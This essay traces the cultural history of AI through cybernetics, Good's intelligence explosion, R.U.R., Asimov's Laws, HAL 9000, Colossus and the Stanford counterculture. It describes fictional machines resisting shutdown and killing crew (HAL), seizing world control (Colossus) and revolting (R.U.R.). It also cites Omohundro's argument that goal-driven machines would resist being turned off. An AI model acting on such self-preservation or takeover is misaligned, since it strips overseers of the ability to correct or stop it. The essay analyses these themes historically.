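# The cultural history of artificial intelligence: counterculture, rationalists, Marxism and science fiction

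## What AI culture is and how influence on it can be shown

In November 2023 xAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company, opened a chatbot named Grok to a limited number of users in the United States. xAI's *Announcing Grok* (2023) described it as "modeled after the Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy", the electronic travel guide in Douglas Adams's comic science fiction. The name comes from a novel the announcement does not mention, Robert Heinlein's *Stranger in a Strange Land* (1961), where "grok" is a Martian verb (Fortune, 2023). According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Grok*, the verb literally means "to drink" but nearly always stands for deep, intuitive understanding. The entry also says that science fiction fans and the counterculture writers of the late 1960s took up the word. An underground newspaper in Pittsburgh used it as its title for most of 1970.

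Programmers used the word too. The entry for *grok* in the Jargon File, a glossary of hacker slang, credits Heinlein's novel, and a writer in Prospect remembers professors in the 1980s warning computer science classes that a point might be "hard to grok". The word could have passed from Heinlein to hippies to programmers to Musk, but programmers could also have taken it straight from the novel, which is the simpler guess because the glossary credits Heinlein.

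AI culture is the shared stories, values, fears and loyalties through which people interpret thinking machines. A lot of it formed before any machine did much that looked like thinking. Engineers share it as much as their audiences do, though C. Dianne Martin argued in 1993 that journalists had spread the image of the computer as an "awesome thinking machine" while computer scientists tried to correct it. Natale and Ballatore (2017), in *Imagining the thinking machine*, tested this claim on two magazines with an expert readership, *Scientific American* and *New Scientist*. They gathered roughly 1,800 articles, mostly from between 1950 and 1975, and read about 100 from each magazine closely. They found that leading AI researchers had put the "AI myth" into their own articles, for instance by presenting current failures as problems that would soon be solved.

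Natale and Ballatore use "myth" in the sense of the media scholar Vincent Mosco, who calls myths living or dead regardless of whether they are true. A belief about thinking machines can influence funding and careers whether it is right or wrong. We cannot infer from two magazines what the general public believed, but they are enough to show that the scientists were part of the culture.

### Four lineages

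AI culture takes its characters from science fiction. The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), though Čapek's robots are artificial living creatures. Isaac Asimov first set out his Three Laws of Robotics in a 1942 story. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the linguist Emily M. Bender argues that technologists who speak earnestly of thinking machines still rely on their audiences' familiarity with such stories.

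The counterculture of the 1960s and 1970s included the youth movements that rejected bureaucratic, military and corporate life. Some of its members saw the computer as a tool of that life, while others hoped it would help them escape it. Richard Brautigan's 1967 poem "All Watched Over by Machines of Loving Grace" appears to share that hope.

Marxist writing on machinery is older than either, going back to notebooks Karl Marx wrote in 1857 and 1858. Its questions are who owns the machine and what happens to the people who work beside it. Later Marxists applied those questions to automation and then to AI.

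The rationalists are the community around LessWrong, a website that opened in 2009 for people who wanted to reason better and worried about danger from AI. Effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good, developed alongside it and brought money. Many outsiders learned of both groups' ideas through the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* judged that Bostrom contributed less originality than rigour, which he applied to "a messy corpus of ideas" from the margins of academic life.

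### Cybernetics and artificial intelligence

These groups were talking about more than one science. In 1948 the mathematician Norbert Wiener named a new field with his book *Cybernetics*. John von Neumann (1949), in a review of *Cybernetics or control and communication in the animal and the machine*, described its subject as the automatic reactions of purposive mechanisms, "artificial or living", to their surroundings. Wiener took the name from the Greek for governor, as in the governor of a steam engine. A governor reduces the steam when the engine runs too fast, so the engine's speed controls its own steam supply. Cyberneticians looked for the same kind of feedback loop in animals, machines and whole societies.

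The phrase "artificial intelligence" first appeared in a 1955 proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, according to a history column in Communications of the ACM. John McCarthy, a young assistant professor at Dartmouth, wrote the proposal with Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon. They conjectured that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The workshop took place in 1956.

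McCarthy gave two reasons for coining "artificial intelligence" rather than using the fashionable term "cybernetics" in a review of *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, a collection of essays by sociologists and philosophers. McCarthy thought cybernetics' concentration on analog feedback was misguided, and did not want to choose between treating Wiener as a "guru" and arguing with him. Bender is more critical, describing the term as marketing from the start, meant to group unrelated problems together and please a funder. The two accounts are compatible, although McCarthy did not mention pleasing funders in the review.

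AI and cybernetics also differed technically. McCarthy recalled that Dartmouth was where people first publicly stressed that the way to AI was to program computers, whereas the cyberneticians had thought in terms of building special machines. But the break with cybernetics was incomplete. Piero Scaruffi's online history *Intelligence is not Artificial* calls the workshop a reaction against cybernetics, yet lists the cyberneticians Warren McCulloch, Ross Ashby and Julian Bigelow among its visitors. The workshop's agenda included neural networks, which had come out of the cybernetic tradition. The web page *On AI vs/as cybernetics* quotes a 2018 remark by the machine learning researcher Michael I. Jordan that Wiener's intellectual agenda had come to dominate the field under McCarthy's label.

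The split between cybernetics and AI matters to the history of beliefs about machines because hippies and Marxists mostly responded to cybernetics, while rationalists mostly responded to AI. Brautigan's poem looks forward to "a cybernetic ecology" in which people, animals and computers keep one another in balance. Marxist arguments about automation tended to be about who exercised control over whom. The rationalists worry mainly about a machine that out-thinks everyone, and say little about balance. Readers who treat all three as judgments of a single technology will see contradictions where the groups were discussing different things.

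### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The argument that the rationalists inherited is older than their movement by more than forty years. Irving John Good was a British statistician who had worked on wartime codebreaking with Alan Turing. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, set it out in a few sentences, which come apart into five steps:

1. Define an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
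2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would fall far behind.
5. The first such machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

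Steps 2 and 3 follow almost entirely from the definition. The argument depends mostly on step 4, which Good supports less well than his word "unquestionably" suggests. A machine that can design a better machine might not design a much better one, or do it quickly, and each improvement might be harder to find than the last. Good did address two objections. The computing pioneer B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that building a machine as clever as a man was pointless, since people can already make human brains by having children. Good replied that if such a machine were possible at all, one costing twice as much could probably be ultraintelligent. The other objection came from a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its successor for fear of losing its job. Good answered that such a machine could gradually improve itself instead.

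Nothing in the first four steps makes the proviso in step 5 likely to hold. Good expected the machine to explain how people could control it, which is odd because it would already have to be cooperative when they asked. Three years earlier, Good (1962) had made a more political suggestion, that there should eventually be only one such machine, under the United Nations, because several might come into conflict.

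Good was still not a pessimist in 1965. The paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good put the machine's worth at a "megakeynes", a million times the economist John Maynard Keynes's value to the world, while granting that "the sign is uncertain" and that humanity might become redundant. Nobody had built such a machine by 2000, though Good had thought it more probable than not that someone would.

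Later writers have quoted different amounts of the passage. Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay, which The Decoder's *The Coming Technological Singularity* reprints, includes the proviso, but Vinge complains that Good did not pursue the idea to its most disturbing consequences, since such a machine would not be anyone's tool. MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* leaves the proviso out, ending the quotation at "need ever make" with a full stop where Good had a comma. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a rationalist organisation that mainly studies how to control such machines, so it can hardly have wanted to hide the proviso. James Barrat observed in Gizmodo that people quoting the paragraph almost always omit both the proviso and the paper's hopeful first sentence.

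For the source of Good's idea, which became the rationalists' founding argument, Yorick Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, points to Turing's 1951 warning that machines might come to think more intelligently than people do. Good's wartime connection with Turing makes a debt plausible, but at the crucial sentence Good cites only three earlier pieces of his own. Turing is not in the reference list, though the cyberneticians Ashby, Grey Walter and Gordon Pask are. Good also remarks that hardly anyone outside science fiction makes the point about control, and adds that it is "sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously".

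### Sociotechnical imaginaries

Scholars call the hopeful, official part of AI culture a sociotechnical imaginary. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim defined the term in 2009 as a picture of a desirable future that a technology will supposedly bring. Many people must share the picture, institutions must sustain it, and somebody must perform it in public. Jasanoff and Kim first had governments in mind, but *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) applies the idea to companies by comparing two essays from autumn 2024, *The Intelligence Age* by Sam Altman of OpenAI and *Machines of Loving Grace* by Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

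Amodei's essay is about ten times as long as Altman's and much more hedged, but Barkett finds the same four moves in both. Each man says he is not a prophet and then makes prophecies. Each also presents very capable AI as the next stage of history, admits risks while staying optimistic overall, and makes his own firm look indispensable without presenting it as a business. Barkett infers that the pattern reflects the firms' position more than their leaders' personalities. Two essays are weak evidence for this, and Barkett allows that imitation or shared market pressure may explain part of the similarity. The concept is useful for describing what a culture hopes for, but much less useful for finding out where that hope came from.

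### Four kinds of evidence

McCarthy had a complaint about historians who reconstruct influence from publication dates. Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence looks like an obvious source for the Dartmouth group. But when McCarthy asked a panel of AI pioneers, in about 1979, who had read it early in their work, nobody had. It became well known only after a popular anthology reprinted it in 1956. "Actual influences depend on what is actually read", McCarthy concluded. Claims of influence can rest on four kinds of evidence, here in rough order of strength:

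1. People's own testimony: McCarthy wrote that the name "artificial intelligence" was partly an escape from cybernetics.
2. Shared members and money: Luke Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, compiled a timeline of early AI fears for LessWrong, and later worked for Open Philanthropy, a funder close to effective altruism.
3. Direct textual borrowing: Amodei took an essay title from Brautigan's poem, as Daily Maverick (2024) noted.
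4. Mere resemblance: a critic whom McCarthy quotes wrote that AI scientists believe in their revolution "like the communists of old".

The order is only rough, because a word-for-word quotation can be better evidence than a vague memory. Testimony can also mislead, because people have reasons to claim some influences and disown others. The Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, dismissed the "robot rebellion" as science fiction and said it was interested in "rational analyses of AI risks, not storytelling". That was fair about this one plot, but the institute's own name used a word that Vinge, a science fiction novelist, had made popular.

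Membership and funding can show that ideas had a way to spread, but not which ideas did. A borrowed phrase shows contact with a text, though not necessarily agreement with it. Brautigan's poem is a hard case because its tone is unclear. Christian (2025), writing in the journal *Daedalus*, finds it inscrutable and asks whether it is earnest, ironic or sinister. A chief executive can borrow the poem's title without choosing among these readings.

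Most of the bad history relies on resemblance, as the remark about communists shows. According to the biographical memoir *John McCarthy (1927-2011)*, McCarthy's father was a labour organiser who became business manager of the *Daily Worker*, the newspaper of the Communist Party USA. This is a fact about McCarthy's childhood, and the critic's comparison is an insult. Neither is evidence that any Marxist idea entered the research, though together they seem to suggest a Marxist origin for AI. Evidence of influence would have to come from a letter, a memoir or a citation. McCarthy's own example of how to do this history properly was Herbert Stoyan, a historian of the programming language LISP, who began the work in East Germany while unable to travel. Stoyan wrote to everyone involved in the early work, collected whatever documents they would copy, and then checked their memories against the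 documents.

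## Robots in fiction from R.U.R. to HAL 9000

Karel Čapek wrote *R.U.R.* in 1920, and it opened in Prague the following January. The English text, *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (1923), is set on an island where a company makes artificial people and ships them abroad by the thousand. The factory mixes them from a chemical paste, weaves their nerves in a spinning mill and sells them for $150 each, clothes included. An old scientist named Rossum had first tried to make a man to prove that God was unnecessary. Young Rossum, an engineer, thought this a waste of time and left out everything a worker did not need.

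Harry Domin, the general manager, explains the business to Helena Glory, who is visiting on behalf of a league that wants to free the Robots. Domin says that the best worker is the cheapest one and that a working machine "must not play the piano". One Robot replaces two and a half workmen and costs less than a cent an hour, including food. Alquist, the company's builder, objects that workers all over the world will lose their jobs. Domin agrees, but promises that within ten years goods will cost practically nothing and nobody will have to work.

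Ten years later, American workers have revolted and smashed Robots, people have given Robots guns to use against the rebels, and governments have bought Robots as soldiers. Human births have stopped. Universities petition the company to limit production, but the shareholders refuse, and governments want bigger armies. Then a Robot organisation founded at Havre orders Robots everywhere to kill all mankind and go back to work. They spare only Alquist, because he works with his hands. Helena has burned the formula for making Robots, and the Robots cannot reproduce. They are dying out too, until two of the newer ones fall in love in the epilogue.

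While the Robots surround the house, the managers argue about whose fault it is. Dr Gall, the chief physiologist, confesses that he made a few hundred Robots more like people, and the leader of the revolt is one of them. Gall says he did it for his own satisfaction, but Helena insists that she asked him to. Busman, who runs the commercial side, replies that one altered Robot in a million does not matter. He blames the number of Robots, and says the managers could not have made fewer because "It's the demand that controls the output." Čapek never settles whether the revolt was caused by Gall's changes to the Robots or by the demand for them.

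### From flesh to metal

Most people who wrote about the play in the 1920s saw the Robots as workers. Higbie (2012), in *Why Do Robots Rebel?*, compared how the American general press and labour press responded to the New York production, which opened in October 1922 and ran for more than 180 performances. John Corbin of the *New York Times* thought the play showed that the enemy of civilisation was "the mechanized human being". Rosa Knuuti, writing for the Industrial Workers of the World, a radical union, wrote that the "people" whom the Robots kill are the ruling class. An electricians' union journal responded cheerfully and admired the Robots for forming a union. In London, G. K. Chesterton assumed in a public debate that the play was about industry and capitalism (The Spectator, 1923).

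They had good grounds in the text, which includes a price list, a manifesto and, in the epilogue, a Central Committee of Robots. Čapek was less pleased with the attention to Robots in the London debate, and replied that he was "much more interested in men than in Robots" (quoted in Seton Hill University's *RUR*). English-speaking audiences also saw a somewhat different play from the Czech one. Kinyon (1999), in *The Phenomenology of Robots*, points out that the translation left out Damon, a character Kinyon considers central to the play's philosophy.

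The robot then became a machine within about fifteen years. In the first New York production the Robots wore plain matching uniforms and angular haircuts. By 1929 they had riveted helmets, and in a 1938 BBC television version they wore metal helmets and shoulder pads. In January 1929 a British showman arrived in New York with a talking metal figure called Eric Robot, which had "R.U.R." across its chest but otherwise didn't draw on the play. In 1933 the *New York Times* remarked that "robot" had once meant men reduced to machines but now meant machines raised almost to the level of humanity.

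Higbie connects the change with unemployment. During the Depression people worried less about workers rising up and more about machines taking their jobs. He also sees the change as both a partial victory for labour writers, who had fought the image of workers as a mindless mass, and a sign of capital's power over how people imagined work. He documents the new images thoroughly, but this last point is an interpretation that images alone could hardly prove.

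Čapek had a different objection. In a newspaper column of June 1935, translated as *The Author of the Robots Defends Himself* (1996), he insisted that his robots were chemical and contained no cogwheels. He refused all responsibility for the idea that machines could replace people, or that life, love or rebellion could awaken in them. He had meant to protest against his age's superstitious faith in machinery, and he conceded that he "was defeated". Čapek was defending the mystery of life, while Higbie regrets the disappearance of the worker. The worker's disappearance matters more to later arguments about AI, because an audience that sees workers kill the directors of a company has to think about the company, but if steel machines do the killing, it can think about the machines instead.

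### The Three Laws and a robot running in circles

Isaac Asimov's robots are metal from the start, and they cannot rebel, because their makers have built three rules into their brains. Asimov (1942), in *Runaround*, first set them out in full. Paraphrased, they are:

1. A robot must not injure a person, or let a person come to harm by doing nothing.
2. A robot must obey people's orders, unless that would break the First Law.
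3. A robot must protect itself, unless that would break the First or Second Law.

In the story, two engineers, Powell and Donovan, are on Mercury with a robot called Speedy. The equipment that shields them from the sun is failing, and they need selenium to repair it. Donovan sends Speedy to a selenium pool seventeen miles away, and five hours later he has not come back. The men find him running in circles around the pool, reciting Gilbert and Sullivan as if he were drunk.

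Powell works out why. Donovan gave the order casually, so the Second Law pulls Speedy only weakly towards the pool. Speedy is also "as expensive as a battleship", so his makers strengthened his Third Law. Volcanic activity around the pool puts him in more danger the closer he gets.

If P is the pull of the order, D(r) is the danger at distance r from the pool, and S is the strength of Speedy's self-preservation, he stops approaching where P = S × D(r). The danger drives him back if he goes any closer, and the order draws him in again if he moves further away. A weaker order or a stronger Third Law increases this distance. The balance fixes his distance from the pool but not which side of it he is on, so he can circle it indefinitely.

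The First Law does not help yet, because nobody has told Speedy that the men will die without the selenium. The men use chemicals to increase the danger near him, but this only shifts him to a different circle. Finally, Powell walks out into the lethal sunlight where Speedy can see him. Because a person is now in immediate danger, the First Law outweighs the other two, and Speedy runs to rescue him.

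As worded, the Laws are a strict ranking, so an order should override self-preservation however casually somebody gives it. In Speedy's brain, though, the Laws act with different strengths, and a strong enough lower Law can cancel a weak higher one. The fault lies in this balance of strengths rather than in a badly chosen rule. The manufacturer had a sensible commercial reason for changing one of the strengths, and Donovan had no particular reason to sound urgent, so neither did anything that looked like a mistake.

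Asimov had become tired of stories in which robots destroy their makers, and wanted to write about robots as industrial products with safety features. He later defended the Laws, arguing that good tools of every kind already follow something like them. But he also needed plots, and in *The Rest of the Robots* (1964) he acknowledged that the Laws were just ambiguous enough to keep supplying new ones. Because the Laws keep going wrong in the stories, the stories are a poor argument for adopting them as a finished safety system.

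AI researchers have mostly used Asimov's Laws to state the problem. Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, in *The First Law of Robotics* (1994), credited Asimov as their inspiration and asked how a programmer could define "harm", and how a software agent could check for it without endless computation. The clause about inaction is especially troublesome, since a robot that followed it literally might never let anybody smoke or climb a ladder. Weld and Etzioni's own proposals were much narrower, such as letting users specify conditions that the agent must leave undisturbed. Robin Murphy and David Woods, in *Beyond Asimov* (2009), objected that the Laws place responsibility on robots instead of people. Their replacement for the First Law forbids people to deploy a robot unless the whole system of humans and machines meets high safety and ethical standards.

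In January 2024 Google DeepMind described AutoRT, a system in which a language model chose tasks for robots, guided by a written "Robot Constitution" partly inspired by Asimov's Laws. DeepMind warned that such instructions could not guarantee safety, so it also limited the force on the robots' joints and kept a human supervisor nearby with an off switch.

### HAL 9000 and Colossus

HAL 9000 runs the spaceship in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), which Stanley Kubrick wrote with Arthur C. Clarke. He talks pleasantly, plays chess and reads lips. During a voyage to Jupiter, he predicts that a component will fail, but the astronauts Bowman and Poole find nothing wrong with it. After they discuss disconnecting him, HAL kills Poole and three hibernating colleagues. He tries to shut Bowman out of the ship, but Bowman gets in and disconnects him piece by piece.

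Kubrick took advice from Marvin Minsky and I. J. Good. Minsky recalled in *HAL's Legacy* (1997), a collection edited by David Stork, that Kubrick had shown him a computer set covered in coloured labels. Minsky said that it was pretty, but that a real machine would probably consist of plain black boxes, and Kubrick had the set changed. Good consulted on supercomputers, but the details of his advice are less clear. In the novel Clarke wrote alongside the film, "Minsky and Good" discover in the 1980s how to grow neural networks automatically. Minsky was an odd choice for this role, since he and Seymour Papert published a well-known critique of simple neural networks in 1969. None of this links either adviser to HAL's breakdown.

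The film only hints at why HAL breaks down. After he is disconnected, a recorded message reveals that he alone on board had known the true purpose of the voyage. Clarke's novel explains that Mission Control had told HAL to hide this purpose from Bowman and Poole, although he was designed to report information truthfully, and that the conflict gradually made him unreliable. His errors led to talk of disconnecting him, and HAL, who had never slept, understood disconnection as death. Kubrick told the critic Joseph Gelmis instead that HAL had an emotional crisis because he could not accept evidence of his own fallibility.

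In Clarke's version, HAL resembles Speedy in that both receive instructions that make sense separately but conflict in circumstances nobody planned for. Speedy's First Law can resolve the conflict, but nobody has told HAL which instruction takes priority, or that the crew's lives matter more than either.

HAL's resistance to being switched off also resembles a later technical argument. *Echoes of myth and magic in the language of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay on fiction and AI research, quotes Stephen Omohundro's 2008 warning that even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off unless its designers took special precautions. He reasoned that a machine pursuing almost any goal does better if it keeps running, so it would resist even without a fear of death. The similarity is not evidence that he got the idea from Clarke.

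In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), based on a 1966 novel by D. F. Jones, the United States gives a computer called Colossus control of its nuclear missiles so that no human error or panic can start a war. Colossus discovers a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and demands a connection to it. When the two governments cut the link, the machines launch missiles until the governments restore it. The joined system then takes over the world, announces that war is finished and predicts that people will come to love it. Unlike HAL, whose designers gave him incompatible instructions, Colossus has one clear job, to prevent war, and does it far more thoroughly than its makers wanted. For a viewer worried about AI, this is arguably the more disturbing film, because Colossus has no malfunction to fix.

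Jones's novel *Colossus* has the same name as a codebreaking machine that Good worked with during the war. The British government was still keeping the machine secret when Jones published the novel, so the shared name is probably a coincidence.

### What researchers said they took from the stories

Minsky left the clearest testimony. He was fourteen when "Runaround" came out, and he later said that after it appeared he "never stopped thinking about how minds might work". *Echoes of myth and magic* takes the remark from a 1992 newspaper tribute to Asimov. Minsky may have been generous because it was a tribute, and he may have misremembered his motive after fifty years. Still, he named the specific story that influenced him. It led him to ask how a robot would think, but he does not credit Asimov with an answer, and his research did not consist of building the Three Laws.

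Joseph Engelberger, whose company Unimation built the first industrial robots, also credited Asimov's stories with drawing him to the subject, and Asimov later wrote a foreword for one of his books. In 1961 Unimation's first robot, a mechanical arm, began lifting hot metal castings at a General Motors plant in New Jersey. It did not have Asimov's Laws built in, and it did the kind of manual work for which Domin's company makes robots in R.U.R.

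Some researchers wrote fiction themselves. Minsky published a thriller, *The Turing Option* (1992), with the novelist Harry Harrison. John McCarthy's short story "The Robot and the Baby" is closer to Asimov's stories. In it, a household robot must not act as if it had feelings, because its makers do not want people to grow attached to it. A neglected baby will die unless somebody shows him affection, and his mother orders the robot to love him. The robot reasons, in something close to McCarthy's own logical notation, that it cannot love the child but can pretend to, and that saving him justifies breaking the rule. The public becomes fascinated with the robot anyway. McCarthy used the story to think through a design problem, but it does not show that fiction gave him the idea of AI.

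Donahue (2021), in *Android Linguistics*, offers a reason for the close connection between AI research and fiction. Most sciences study things that exist, but intelligent machines, the main object of AI, had "never been observed", so researchers had to connect present software with imagined future machines. This plausibly explains why AI researchers would find fiction useful, but it cannot establish which stories any particular researcher used.

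Other claims rest on much less evidence. Jordan, in *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word ‘Robot’*, calls *R.U.R.*'s debt to Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* substantial, mainly because both works have arrogant creators and end in bloodshed. Jordan has better evidence that later scriptwriters knew of Čapek, since *Star Trek*, *Doctor Who* and *Futurama* all refer to him. Schmer-Galunder (2026), in *Culture in the Code*, suggests that an inheritance including *R.U.R.*, HAL and the *Terminator* films "may explain" why people in AI now divide into those who expect doom and those who want to speed up AI development. This is possible, but the paper cites no one in either camp who says so, and people could reach both positions from Good's argument without seeing any of the films.

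### Lem and Astro Boy

The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem came to robots through cybernetics, after reading Norbert Wiener's work for a scientific discussion circle in Kraków after the war. He complained that the Three Laws gave a false picture of what was technically possible. In his *Golem XIV* (1981), the American military builds a series of supercomputers to plan strategy, but the machines become too intelligent to care about it. Golem lectures on human shortcomings and then stops speaking. Unlike Colossus, it doesn't want to rule anybody, and any fear it inspires comes from how little people interest it.

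Japan's best-known robot, Astro Boy, is much friendlier. Osamu Tezuka began the comic *Astro Boy* in 1952, and the television series followed in 1963. A scientist builds a robot boy to replace his dead son, rejects him because he cannot grow, and sells him to a circus. A kinder professor rescues the robot, who then defends both people and robots. Many writers credit Astro Boy with making the Japanese comfortable with robots. A typical piece of evidence for the wider claim about Japanese culture, found in the Australian magazine Overland, is a remark by a master of traditional Japanese wooden automata.

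Decent testimony suggests that *Astro Boy* mattered to engineers. Masato Hirose, who led the development of Honda's walking robot ASIMO, recalled that his managers had told him to build a robot like Astro Boy. Honda maintains that the name ASIMO is an abbreviation and has nothing to do with Asimov. The comic is less optimistic than its reputation suggests. Its robots suffer discrimination, and some revolt. Tezuka later regretted that readers had taken it for simple praise of technology, much as Čapek had regretted that people pictured his robots as steel machines.

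The evidence about the Japanese public is weaker still. Christoph Bartneck and colleagues gave 467 people from seven countries a questionnaire on negative attitudes to robots, and reported in 2007 that the Japanese were less positive than the stereotype suggests and the Americans were the most positive. About half of the participants came from online communities for owners and fans of Sony's robot dog, so the samples did not represent their countries, and the study did not test the effect of any comic. In *Does Japan Really Have Robot Mania?* (2009), Karl MacDorman and colleagues compared staff at a Japanese and an American university, using tests of automatic associations as well as direct questions. The Japanese staff had far more experience of robots, but both groups more readily associated pleasant things with people and weapons with robots.

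## Hippies, hackers and the Stanford AI laboratory

In the autumn of 1964, students at the University of California, Berkeley, fought the administration for the right to campaign on campus. The university registered students with punch cards, which stored data as holes that a computer could read, and some protesters wore the cards with their printed warning not to fold, spindle or mutilate. According to *Cold War Meets Counterculture*, a review in Reason magazine of a history of the period, the cards stood for everything dehumanising about postwar America. That December a student, Mario Savio, compared the university to a machine and urged a crowd to throw their bodies on its gears. Few of his listeners had probably used a computer, and they knew computers as machines that belonged to the armed forces, large companies and the registrar.

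*The Making of a Counter Culture* (Roszak, 1969) turned this mood into a theory and made the word "counterculture" famous. Roszak called the counterculture's enemy "technocracy", meaning the corporate and technological regime that dominated industrial society (The Nation, 2025). In a technocracy, politicians defer to experts and experts appeal to science, so ordinary people have no one they can challenge over a decision.

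Three years later, in *Spacewar*, Stewart Brand (1972) told *Rolling Stone* readers that computers were coming to the people and that this was good news, "maybe the best since psychedelics". He had just spent an evening at an artificial intelligence laboratory funded by the Defense Department.

### Stewart Brand and the Whole Earth Catalog

Fred Turner (2006), in *Stewart Brand Meets the Cybernetic Counterculture*, explains this reversal largely through Brand's life. The text is a chapter of *From Counterculture to Cyberculture*, the book that Reason was reviewing. As a nineteen-year-old at Stanford in 1957, Brand wrote in his diary that if the Soviets invaded he would become "a gear with its place on a certain axle of the Communist machine". He wrote that he would fight for individualism and personal liberty, not for his country, capitalism or even democracy. Turner argues that to students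 like Brand the Soviet soldier and the American middle manager looked much alike, since each took orders inside a huge bureaucracy.

Cybernetics gave Brand a way to imagine order without anyone in command. He first met this kind of thinking in the biology classes of Paul Ehrlich, who taught that living things and their surroundings form systems in constant exchange. After Stanford, Brand spent two years in the army, gave up training as a Ranger, and used his weekend leave to visit artists in New York who were reading Norbert Wiener. The composer John Cage and the painter Robert Rauschenberg were among the leading figures in that scene. John Brockman, a friend of Brand's who introduces Turner's chapter, remembers visiting him in California in 1968 while he was preparing the first *Whole Earth Catalog*. Brand's wife Lois worked on the layout all day while the two men underlined a copy of Wiener's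 *Cybernetics* that Cage had given Brockman.

The *Catalog* offered "access to tools" to people leaving the cities to live in communes, and it featured geodesic domes alongside buckskin vests. Its statement of purpose began, "We are as gods and might as well get good at it." The 1971 edition was a number-one bestseller and won a National Book Award.

Turner's book divides the counterculture into two wings. The New Left, which included the Berkeley protesters, wanted to change society through politics. The people he calls New Communalists thought politics was part of the problem and looked instead to communes, tools and changes in consciousness. A New Communalist could object to the registrar's computer because it was large and belonged to the registrar, but still want a small computer. This split explains how the same generation could both oppose computers and place hope in them.

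Brand's diaries and Brockman's memory are good evidence for where Brand's ideas came from, but Brand's article is a better source for what the engineers thought.

### A night of Spacewar

The Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, or SAIL, occupied an abandoned, half-built laboratory in the hills above the university. In *SAIL Away*, Les Earnest (1995) recalls that he and John McCarthy set it up there in the mid-1960s. In October 1972 Brand organised a tournament in its console room of Spacewar, a game in which players steer spaceships around a screen and try to shoot one another. There was free beer, and first prize was a year's subscription to *Rolling Stone*.

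About two dozen people crowded into the half-dark room. Earnest, the laboratory's executive officer, had nothing to do and went out for beer. Up to five ships appeared at once, falling towards a sun that would destroy them, so players had to fire their engines and get into orbit while aiming. They gained a point for a kill, lost a point for dying, and gained another for being the lone survivor. After firing two torpedoes, a ship could not fire again for three seconds. Bruce Baumgart, who worked on sensing for a robot vehicle, won the five-player contest.

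Brand saw posters around the building against the Vietnam War and Richard Nixon, and a hallway-length banner that read "SOLVING TODAY'S PROBLEMS TOMORROW". The signs on the doors were in the elvish script from J. R. R. Tolkien's novels. The director's office was called Imladris, after the elves' refuge, the coffee room was the Prancing Pony and the computer room was Mordor. A computer-controlled vending machine, also named the Prancing Pony, sold food on credit at all hours. Brand said he had not been anywhere so busy since the Acid Tests, the LSD parties held by the novelist Ken Kesey's circle. He guessed that at least half of computer scientists were "heads", or drug users.

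Brand had arranged the event he was reporting, and people who stay up to play Spacewar may not be typical of a laboratory. Earnest told him that the players came more from the support groups than from the research groups, who "tend to get their kicks out of research". Baumgart was an exception. Although Brand's article supplies the most famous evidence for a countercultural AI laboratory, it is mostly about things other than AI. It gives the laboratory's work on speech, vision and robot hands only a few sentences before moving on to computer networks, a portable computer for children and a people's computer centre in San Francisco. Brand had little respect for machine intelligence as it stood, and wrote that computers know nothing, though they are good at building models and answering "What if" questions.

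The game also predated the hippies. Steve Russell and his friends wrote the first version at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1961 and 1962, when Russell was a young programmer working for McCarthy. MIT had a new PDP-1, an early small computer with a screen, and they wanted a better demonstration than the patterns somebody had already programmed. When Brand asked why spaceships were the obvious choice, Russell said he had just finished E. E. "Doc" Smith's Lensman novels, whose heroes flee across the galaxy and have to invent their way out of trouble. "That sort of action was the thing that suggested Spacewar", he said.

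Russell named the books, the quality he took from them and what he made with it, which is about as good as testimony of influence gets. Brand then goes slightly beyond that testimony. The game had an emergency button that sent a ship into "hyperspace", from which it returned at a random place or blew up. Brand prints a passage from Smith about a "hyper-spatial tube" beside Russell's explanation of this feature, but Russell doesn't say there that he got the idea from Smith. He probably did, since he had just read the books, but the only evidence Brand presents for this detail is the resemblance.

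### Building minds and augmenting people

McCarthy wanted a machine that could do the thinking itself. *The computer got it wrong* (Searson, 2022), an undergraduate thesis most useful as a guide to McCarthy's papers, quotes a definition from notes he had made by 1956. A thinking machine would succeed when it could do any task commonly called intellectual as well as an intelligent human, though it would not have to solve every problem that anyone could state. In a 1968 proposal to build computers with "eyes, ears, and hands", McCarthy said he would leave the word "robot" to the science fiction writers.

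Douglas Engelbart, at the nearby Stanford Research Institute, wanted computers to make people better at thinking. The programmer Bill Joy tells Engelbart's story in *The Dream of a Lifetime* (2005), a review of John Markoff's book *What the Dormouse Said* in MIT Technology Review. As a navy radar technician, Engelbart had come across Vannevar Bush's idea of the memex, a desk-sized machine that would store all of a person's books and letters and find anything in them quickly. In 1950 he pictured himself working on that kind of machine, in front of a large screen full of symbols. In December 1968 he gave a ninety-minute public demonstration in which he edited text on a screen, followed links between documents and mixed words with video. Brand operated a camera.

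Engelbart's example was an architect working at a three-foot screen, with the computer as "clerk". He would have judged the computer a success if it helped the architect design better buildings, whereas McCarthy wanted a machine that could do the architect's job. A reader of the *Whole Earth Catalog* would naturally prefer Engelbart's aim, since it left the person in charge and improved the tools.

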